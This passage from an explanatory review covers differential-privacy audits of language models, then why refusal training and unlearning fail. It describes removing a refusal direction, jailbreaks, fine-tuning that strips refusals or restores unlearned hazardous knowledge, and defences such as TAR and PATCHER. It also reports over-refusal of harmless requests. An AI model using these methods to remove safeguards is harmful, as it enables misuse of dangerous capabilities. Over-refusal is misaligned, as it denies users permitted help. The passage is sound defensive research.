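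*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces guesses with a comparison of canaries' scores. A canary's score is the sum of its noisy traces over thousands of training steps, so the scores of included canaries form one bell curve and those of excluded canaries form another. The auditor estimates the two curves and calculates ε from how far apart they are. For a CIFAR-10 model with a proved ε of 8, this gave a bound of 6.65, compared with 3.33 from the 2023 method and 4.70 from a 2025 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues on the same task.

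The difference matters when a program contains an error. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately introduced three errors into a program with a claimed ε of 8. An audit exposes one of these errors only if the audit's result is above 8.

| Error in the program | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
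| Twice as many steps as the calculation assumed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Examples drawn twice as often as assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The 2023 method would have passed all three faulty programs, including one with a true ε of almost 22. The newest method caught all three, but it also assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that the ordinary training data doesn't affect the measurements. Agrawal and colleagues compared real scores with simulated ones and found a close match except in the extreme tails. Still, an auditor who wants to accuse a developer of a false guarantee would have stronger evidence from a method that doesn't need these assumptions.

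All the white-box audits need the developer's cooperation, because someone has to insert the canaries before training and record the training steps. A person who downloads a finished model can't do this. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes an audit that would need no special training run.

### Audits of language models

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. A good canary has to be unusual enough to stand out but not so strange that the model can't learn it, so they had the model write the canaries itself, at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. They put 3,000 canaries into the training data, kept 3,000 out, and measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each one. These canaries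 were easier to detect than those of earlier designs.

The auditors also tested a common precaution, in which a company keeps the fine-tuned model private and releases only artificial emails written by the model. They trained a second model on the artificial emails and examined it for traces of the original canaries. They could still tell which canaries had been in the original data, and could reconstruct some of the text. Artificial data can therefore leak information even if it doesn't copy any email word for word. The auditors' main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so there is no proved ε to compare them with.

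Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026), in *SnapAudit*, audited systems that put private examples into a language model's prompt and add noise when combining its answers. Running the whole system hundreds of thousands of times would have been too expensive, so they collected 10,000 to 50,000 answers without noise for each version of the prompt and simulated the noise separately. They found two mathematical errors, which even a correct implementation would have reproduced. A classical formula for Gaussian noise gives too little noise when ε is large, so the measured leakage exceeded the claimed limit. In another system, the inventors had miscalculated the sensitivity for the case where all the examples are in one group.

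Google's own test of VaultGemma looked for memorised text. Finding none is weaker evidence of privacy than a failed membership attack would be, because it is easier to detect that a text was in the training data than to extract it.

### How this compares with testing for dangerous capabilities

Fine-tuning a model to see whether a dangerous ability returns is much like auditing a privacy guarantee. If the ability returns after 300 steps, that method can undo the safeguard in 300 steps or fewer. This result can refute a developer's claim, just as an audit can by finding a privacy loss above the published ε.

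The two kinds of test differ when the attack fails. If an audit of a model with a proved ε of 8 finds only 0.39, the auditor still knows that no attack can exceed 8, provided the proof and the code are correct. When an attempt to restore an ability fails, there is no proved limit on what other attacks could recover, and the experiment doesn't show how close the attempt came to succeeding.

The history of one-run audits shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Between 2023 and 2026, the audited ε for the same kind of model doubled from 3.33 to 6.65, although the training method had not changed. Anyone who had treated the lower figure as the real leakage would have badly underestimated it, but even the higher figure was within the proved limit of ε = 8. A better attack could just as easily reduce the training needed to restore a dangerous ability from thousands of steps to a few dozen,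 and without a proved limit, the developer could not rule this out before releasing the model.

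## What does differentially private training cost in usefulness?

Google compared VaultGemma with two ordinary models of similar size: its own Gemma 3 1B and the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *VaultGemma* reports these scores, in per cent. The second column shows the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) |
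|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | near 0 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 39.8 | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 47.9 | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
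| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | not reported | 46.2 | 49.3 |

VaultGemma lost the most performance on TriviaQA, which requires recalling individual facts, and the least on SocialIQA, where general common sense helps a lot. This is consistent with differential privacy, which limits what a model can learn from any one passage.

Google's estimate of a five-year lag, based on the comparison with GPT-2, may be slightly too low. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 on three tests, twice by less than a point, and lost on the other three. (GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is suspiciously high, since it is higher than Gemma 3's.) But privacy doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because Google trained VaultGemma with the data and methods of the previous generation, Gemma 2.

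### Why private models have to be small

The test scores don't reflect how much computing power private training uses. McKenna and colleagues estimate the compute for a training run as six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. VaultGemma has about 1 billion parameters and processed about 53 trillion tokens, so by this formula its training took around 3 × 10²³ operations. A developer who followed the usual advice for ordinary training, 20 tokens per parameter, could have used the same compute to train a model with about 50 billion parameters.

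Private training favours small models because DP-SGD adds noise to every number in the gradient. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping caps each example's gradient at a fixed length. In VaultGemma, the noise at each step was nearly 20,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single sequence could contribute. That noise would have been much larger than the combined gradient from 1,000 sequences, so Google used batches of about 518,000. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) works out the same effect for each layer and uses it to adjust the learning rate, so that a rate tuned on a small private model also works for a larger one.

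A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between model size, batch size and number of steps. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, but they also use each record more often, so beyond some point the noise has to increase too. More steps let the model learn more, but every step leaks some information about the training data, so each step needs more noise to keep the total ε the same. A larger model can learn more, but training adds more noise to it.

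To find the best division of compute, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise and with none. BERT is an older type of language model that fills in missing words. They then fitted a function that predicts a model's loss from its size, the number of training steps and the noise in the average gradient. For 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for an ordinary one. Across moderate values of ε, the best private models are roughly 10 to 50 times smaller than the best ordinary models and need 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaves more as it does at ε = 1 than without noise.

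More compute also stops helping at some point. The table shows their estimates of where this happens for ε = 4. A lower loss is better.

| Records in the training data | Compute beyond which gains are small (operations) | Best model size (parameters) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
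| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |

A developer who reaches this point needs more data or a weaker guarantee. Google had 12.7 billion records for VaultGemma, more than most organisations with sensitive data could ever collect.

McKenna and colleagues also report that a well-chosen configuration needs 5 to 100 times less compute than other private training runs. This doesn't mean that private training needs less compute than ordinary training. They compared their best configuration with three fixed ones, each using 10¹⁹ operations. It matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and the largest model with less than a hundredth. The largest model's set-up is close to what a developer would choose for ordinary training.

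These figures come from one type of model and one dataset. Every main run used batches of 1,024, so the larger batch sizes are calculated. But the method seems to carry over. Google repeated it for VaultGemma's design and predicted the final loss to within 1%.

### Factual accuracy

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. The researchers gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A second language model split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

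| Model | 124 articles on AI | 231 articles on science | 250 randomly chosen older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did worse than both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B on every set. Neither is a perfect control, because Gemma 2 2B had the same training data but is twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but had a newer training recipe. The most striking result is on the science set, where VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 even though it had probably trained on those Wikipedia articles, which editors created after GPT-2's training data ended.

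Ramesh and colleagues think the cause is that noise flattens a model's predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If noise weakens what the model learned about the right token, some of that token's probability goes to wrong ones, and the model writes a falsehood instead of leaving the fact out. The researchers demonstrated this in a toy model that learned invented facts about people, foods and places by counting which word followed which. The more noise they added to the counts, the more false statements the model produced.

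They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles. The privately fine-tuned versions spread 90% of their probability over more tokens than the ordinary version did, and the spread grew as ε fell. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can be unsure and still pick the right word most often. Noise also changed the order in which the model ranked possible tokens in the new articles, but not in text from pretraining, which is stronger evidence.

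### A lower limit on the noise

Better methods might reduce these costs, but Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise. Their theorem covers one epoch, or one pass through the data, in which the program shuffles the records and divides them into M equal batches. It assumes the usual worst case, in which the observer sees every noisy update and knows what all the other records contributed, and the record in question has a gradient that reaches the clipping limit. At least one of these inequalities must then hold:

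σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

Here σ is the noise multiplier, and κ measures how much better than blind guessing the observer can do. Blind guessing produces false alarm and miss rates that add up to 1. If the observer can reduce the sum to 1 − x, then κ is x/√2. With 1,000 batches, the developer must either set σ to at least 0.27 or accept that the observer can reduce the sum to about 0.55.

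The proof describes an attack. The observer subtracts the contributions of all the other records from each update, which leaves M readings, one per update. These are all pure noise unless the record was present, in which case one of them is higher by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M pure noise readings is usually below √(2 ln M), so when σ is under the limit, a reading above 1/σ is good evidence that the record was present. An observer who guesses "present" after any such reading detects the record at least half the time and, with 1,000 batches, raises a false alarm at most 11% of the time.

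The result also holds when the program draws each record independently, as VaultGemma's did. The bound on κ is then 37% lower because a record may never be drawn. Training for more epochs doesn't help the developer, since the observer can ignore all but one of them.

The theorem is less of an obstacle than its title suggests. Its lower limit on σ is about 0.2 for VaultGemma, and Google used 0.61. Meeting the limit also does not guarantee privacy. A CIFAR-10 image classifier trained in batches of 128 with σ exactly at the limit has an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch.

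Ertan and van Dijk argue that this much noise already does serious damage. In their tests, the same classifier's accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 82% to 43%. But they had chosen the training settings for an ordinary model and kept most of them for the private one, which McKenna and colleagues found to be a poor strategy. The damage also depends on the batch size, because the program divides the noise by it. Accuracy fell by 18 points with batches of 512 and by 6 with batches of 4,096, although the ordinary model was also less accurate with larger batches because it took fewer steps. Ertan and van Dijk also claim that larger datasets cannot get around the limit, because they calculated that σ would still have to be 0.17 for 5.8 billion images. This claim is weaker because they assumed batches of only 256, and a developer with that much data could use far larger ones, as Google did.

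### What better methods have gained

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes methods that link the noise across steps, so that some of the noise added at one step cancels out later. A company has already used this in a commercial product with a model trained directly on user data. Earlier versions needed a lot of memory to store past noise, but *DP-λCGD* (2026) improves on DP-SGD with essentially the same memory use as DP-SGD.

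Other methods make better use of the noisy gradients. *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) reuses gradients from earlier steps. In private fine-tuning of GPT-2 at ε = 4, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with texts written by people, from 63.7 to 65.3. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned controller to adjust the clipping and noise during training. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 30.5% at ε = 0.5 and about half as much at ε = 8. But Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models often had lower perplexity than ordinary ones and still got more facts wrong, so the reduction in perplexity may not make a model more reliable.

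Improvements found in ordinary training don't fully carry over to private training. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 30 million parameters using several optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Without privacy, the best optimiser's loss was 0.9 lower than the worst one's. At ε = 8, the difference was only 0.25, and the best batch size was at least 15 times larger than without privacy. Their best private model had a loss of 6.33, compared with 4.10 for an ordinary one, which is equivalent to choosing between about 560 equally likely tokens instead of 60. The gap between private and ordinary training would probably be smaller with more data, since they trained on only 586,000 sequences, using the ordinary ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

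Public data helps too. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) found that training on some public text without added noise makes up for much of the slowdown in private pretraining. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses part of the private data to choose the best mixture of public datasets for pretraining, and uses the rest for private fine-tuning. Because the two parts don't overlap, choosing the mixture doesn't increase the total ε.

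### Why private fine-tuning costs less

A company that fine-tunes an ordinary model privately starts with one that already knows grammar and a great many facts. It needs far fewer steps, and it can leave most of the weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, which reduces the noise. Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J and found no significant loss of factual accuracy on topics from pretraining. The cost falls on the new material:

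| GPT-J version | New articles on AI | New articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Final scores were at most about 6 points lower with private fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning, which is a large loss given that ordinary fine-tuning added only 4 to 5 points. On the AI articles, the private version kept about a fifth of that gain at ε = 16 and none of it at ε = 8. The automatic scores may understate the loss. When computer science students checked articles on which both versions had scored at least 50%, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. *DP-SelFT* (2026) also describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, even with methods that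 train only a few weights.

Most of a privately fine-tuned model's usefulness comes from pretraining, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Any dangerous knowledge the model picked up during pretraining would also remain.

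## Why can refusal training and unlearning be reversed?

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge from pretraining by training the model to refuse certain requests or by unlearning, which is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned a subject. Most of the knowledge usually survives both methods. Further training can often bring the knowledge back, sometimes even when the training material doesn't contain it.

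### What refusal training rewards

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trains its models to handle harmful requests. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Another model writes these answers with OpenAI's safety policy in front of it, and a judge model discards the unsafe ones. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and automatic graders score them. For o3, a model from early 2025, the score depended on whether the model had been right to comply or refuse. For GPT-5, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

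reward = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a high reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

The graders see only the request and the final answer, so a refusal earns the same reward whether or not the model could have helped. Nothing in the training therefore pushes the model to lose what it knows. GPT-5's training may even help preserve that knowledge, because the model has to recognise which details are dangerous to leave them out when it gives general information.

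Yuan and colleagues also show how much a trained refusal can depend on wording. They asked o3 twice for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although it could do the calculations. GPT-5's training was safer for ambiguous requests like these, but it too works only on what the model writes.

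### How refusal works inside a model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these activations, meaning the numbers shift in a characteristic way when the concept is present. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal corresponds to a single direction. Removing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

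Researchers have since disagreed about how concentrated refusal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one team that traced refusal to 50 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. It also cites a second team that attributed over 90% of the effect to 5% of the neurons, and a third that bypassed refusal through a single neuron.

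Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. They compared 11 sets of requests that models decline, including hate speech, tasks beyond a model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any one of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

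Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, agree that refusal involves several features, but they found that the extra ones don't serve as backups. In all four models they tested, removing one direction eliminated most of the protection. They call this "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. All six kinds of jailbreak they tried (prompts written to get around refusals) weakened activity along the same direction, by up to 83%.

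These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Even if changing one neuron can disable refusal, other components may also contribute to it. Researchers who remove a direction remove it from every layer, so hundreds of attention heads and neurons may have contributed to that direction. The number of components involved in refusal hardly matters to an attacker who can turn it off by disabling a few of them.

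The training method affects how refusal is built. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three models to refuse in three ways, using largely the same requests. One method had the model imitate good answers, another added written reasoning to those answers, and the third, called ORPO, compared good answers with bad ones. Adding reasoning spread refusal more gradually across the layers in two of the three models. But the models trained with ORPO resisted jailbreaks best, so spreading refusal out didn't by itself make it the hardest to get around. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, one set of jailbreaks succeeded 3% of the time after ORPO, 39% after training with reasoning and 44% after plain imitation. However, the ORPO version also refused 32% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with under 1% for the version trained with reasoning.

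None of these methods seems to remove knowledge. Du and colleagues, as cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that post-training changes the refusal direction but keeps the model's existing representations of knowledge. This is to be expected when the reward depends only on the answer.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could do with its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

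They first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The released model scored zero on one test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it scored higher than human experts. The gain doesn't show exactly how much of this ability the released model already had, because the training also included new biology data and practice in searching the web. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

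In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on one test by a single point and scored lower on the rest. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss was also only slightly better than other open models at most biology tasks. This comparison probably makes the other models look safer than they are, because OpenAI didn't retrain them in the same way.

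These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company assumed that a determined attacker would remove the model's refusals, and it relied on the limits of what the model could do without them. The same reasoning would not support releasing a model that was above the "High" level once its refusals were removed.

### Are unlearned facts deleted or hidden?

Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal training by removing the knowledge. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly while still predicting other text well. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's activations whenever it processes hazardous text. A third trains the model on wrong answers. Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions about the subject, but a model that retains a fact but fails to produce it scores the same as one that has lost it.

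Further training can reveal hidden knowledge, but the results can be misleading. If a tester trains the model on the missing facts and it then answers correctly, the training may have taught it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by using facts that nobody could work out from one another. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded, for example, doesn't help anyone date an unrelated battle. They applied unlearning to all the facts, divided them at random into five groups of 157, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The retraining data didn't contain the facts in the fifth group, so any improvement on them had to come from information still in the weights.

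As a check, they invented birthdays for made-up people and used a model that had never seen these birthdays. After training on some of them, the model correctly answered at most 31% of the multiple-choice questions about the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, all three unlearning methods, and three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of historical events, general exam questions, and questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In every case, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this measure somewhat. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, a "recovery" of 36%. But an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 62%, much closer to the original score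 than to guessing.

This probably happened because unlearning had taught the model a general habit of failing on these subjects. Retraining on some of the facts weakened the habit, so the other facts came back too. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy fell to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep, retraining still restored much of the unlearned material.

When the researchers instead tested facts they had recently added by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods allowed a recovery of less than 35%, about what guessing would produce. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts added this way because they are easy to control, so these tests may make a method look more effective than it would be on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

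Retraining a model on some of the facts and testing it on the rest can show that information is still there, but it can't prove that the information is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering some would not help recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because retraining a model on half of a programming course will improve its performance on the other half even if it had forgotten everything. Helping a person grow a pathogen probably takes both separate facts and general laboratory skill, and only the facts can be tested this way.

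In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to the open model Yi-6B. One method lowered its accuracy on the targeted text from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and brief retraining raised it to about 77%. They retrained the model on the targeted text itself, so this recovery is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the knowledge had remained. But they also found that unlearning had left the model's activations largely intact. Small changes near the end of the network, where the model turns its activations into words, can be enough to make it fail a test.

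Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether retraining can undo the forgetting and whether the model loses other abilities. They found one case that seemed to achieve the ideal of permanent forgetting that affects only its target. Much more often, the forgetting was reversible, or it was permanent because repeated unlearning had ruined the whole model. Some badly damaged models no longer responded to any clever prompt but still recovered after retraining, so a test that used only prompts would have wrongly passed them. None of these methods comes with a proof of deletion, which is the subject of separate research.

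### Rehearsing the attack

If further training is the problem, a developer can try to prepare the model for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following steps:

1. The program makes a copy of the model and attacks it with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning.
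2. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage next time.
4. It also corrects the original model for any loss of general ability.

In effect, the program looks for weights that minimise

a × (harm after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of general ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The difficulty is in how to measure the harm. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with training the attacked copy to make its predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, which eventually held back the simulated attacker from the first step to the last.

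They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, most of them 500 steps long, and compared TAR with unlearning methods, including RMU. The table shows the percentage of questions on hazardous subjects that the models answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge lost with TAR (points) |
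|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 7.5 |

The attacks undid most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. However, TAR reduced general knowledge far more than RMU, which lowered it by at most 1.5 points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at preserving unlearning. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the model with TAR, compared with 73% against the same model with ordinary refusal training.

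TAR also has some failures that its average results don't show. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that it was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of additional weights, and against some learning rates that were not used in its training. Qi and colleagues later showed that changing details such as the random seed or the training data could overturn the original conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reported that TAR did worse than ordinary refusal training. After an attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the TAR version gave harmful answers to 91% of the test requests, compared with 56% for the version with ordinary refusal training.

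### What happens when the attacker keeps training

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, but an attacker can examine the weights before deciding how long to train. With this in mind, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025.

Most of the defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. One of them, Vaccine, trains the model to refuse even while its activations are disturbed, in the hope that refusal will also survive fine-tuning. The others allow harmful training but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP, for example, simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with an error message.

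Zloczower and colleagues found the same weakness in all 15 defences. Each one prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few steps of harmful training, or builds in a property that later training can change, such as scrambled activations on harmful text. After release, attackers can go beyond the limited attacks the model was prepared for.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on the same 9,000 harmful examples. They made three passes through the examples at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. An automatic judge scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 points in each run.

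Harmfulness was higher at the end of the run than at release in all 72 defended runs, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended at 0.515 to 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference to final harmfulness in that setting.

Not all 72 runs were successful attacks, though. The smallest increase was 0.022, and in some runs the model became less useful as it became more harmful. The table shows four examples at the highest learning rate. General ability is the share of 600 standard questions answered correctly.

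| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP left the attacker modestly worse off. VAA trains refusals under small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. With VAA, the attacked Qwen3 model did little better than guessing. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates, the one clear exception in the experiment. But the defended Zephyr was already much weaker than the undefended one, which scored 0.664 at release, and a longer attack might still have succeeded.

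The experiment was limited to one random seed per run, the same data for every attack, and six defences that did not include TAR or RepNoise. But a more skilled attacker would probably have done better, because this one only continued the same attack and didn't adapt it to the defence.

### The case for imperfect defences

A defence can be useful without being permanent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety. Many people who would misuse a model have never trained one, and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. If a simple attack fails, or produces a model that can no longer follow instructions, a novice may give up.

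The evidence for a useful delay is mixed, however. In most of the defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Even the full attack took only 3,375 steps, which might cost tens of dollars. Deterring novices is also not enough if they can download a model whose safeguards someone more skilled has already removed.

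Defenders can also train a model against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, presents PATCHER, a method that does this with less computation. PATCHER attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records how much each weight changes. It then trains the model to answer safely with these changes added to its weights, and reuses them for 1,000 steps before simulating a new attack. TAR has to simulate new attacks for every adjustment it makes. PATCHER took a little over twice as long as ordinary refusal training, or about one and a half times as long when the attack and the defence ran in parallel.

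The researchers tested PATCHER against 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. It reduced the share of harmful answers after the attack from 56% to 18% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 56% to 33% on a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 91% to 56% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Extending the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but extending it further helped less.

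The PATCHER paper also reports that the defence was much weaker when the attacker used a different optimiser, a somewhat higher learning rate or a larger set of examples. When the attacker used one unfamiliar collection of harmful examples, PATCHER reduced the share of harmful answers to one set of test requests only from 76% to 71%. The paper's theorem limits the error in the defender's training signal when the simulated attack is shorter than the real one, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

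Refusals are more useful when outsiders can only send prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues say existing safeguards are substantially robust against jailbreaks. Developers may also be able to fix some of the weaknesses inside models to defend against these attacks. Coalson and Hong repeatedly find a direction inside the model that refusal depends on, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. This gives the model several independent ways to refuse. Across five models, the method reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak to 1.6%, while the models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests.

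At that rate, an attacker would need many attempts on average, which gives a provider that monitors its service a chance to notice them. A new attack could succeed more often than the known attacks that this average is based on, but the provider could then update the model.

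## How do the two approaches compare on memorised text?

Training text that a model can repeat word for word is the only target on which researchers have tried both approaches. Memorisation is easier to test than a dangerous ability because anyone with the original text can check the model's output against it.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. Extraction is good evidence of memorisation only when the match is long, since any fluent writer will produce common five-word phrases by chance. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model may have memorised passages that nobody has extracted.

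### Chat models before and after fine-tuning

Chat models trained to hold a conversation and follow rules seldom repeat their training text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that fine-tuning could make such models repeat it. The table gives the percentage of each model's output that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens.

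| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 11.35 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 1.44 |

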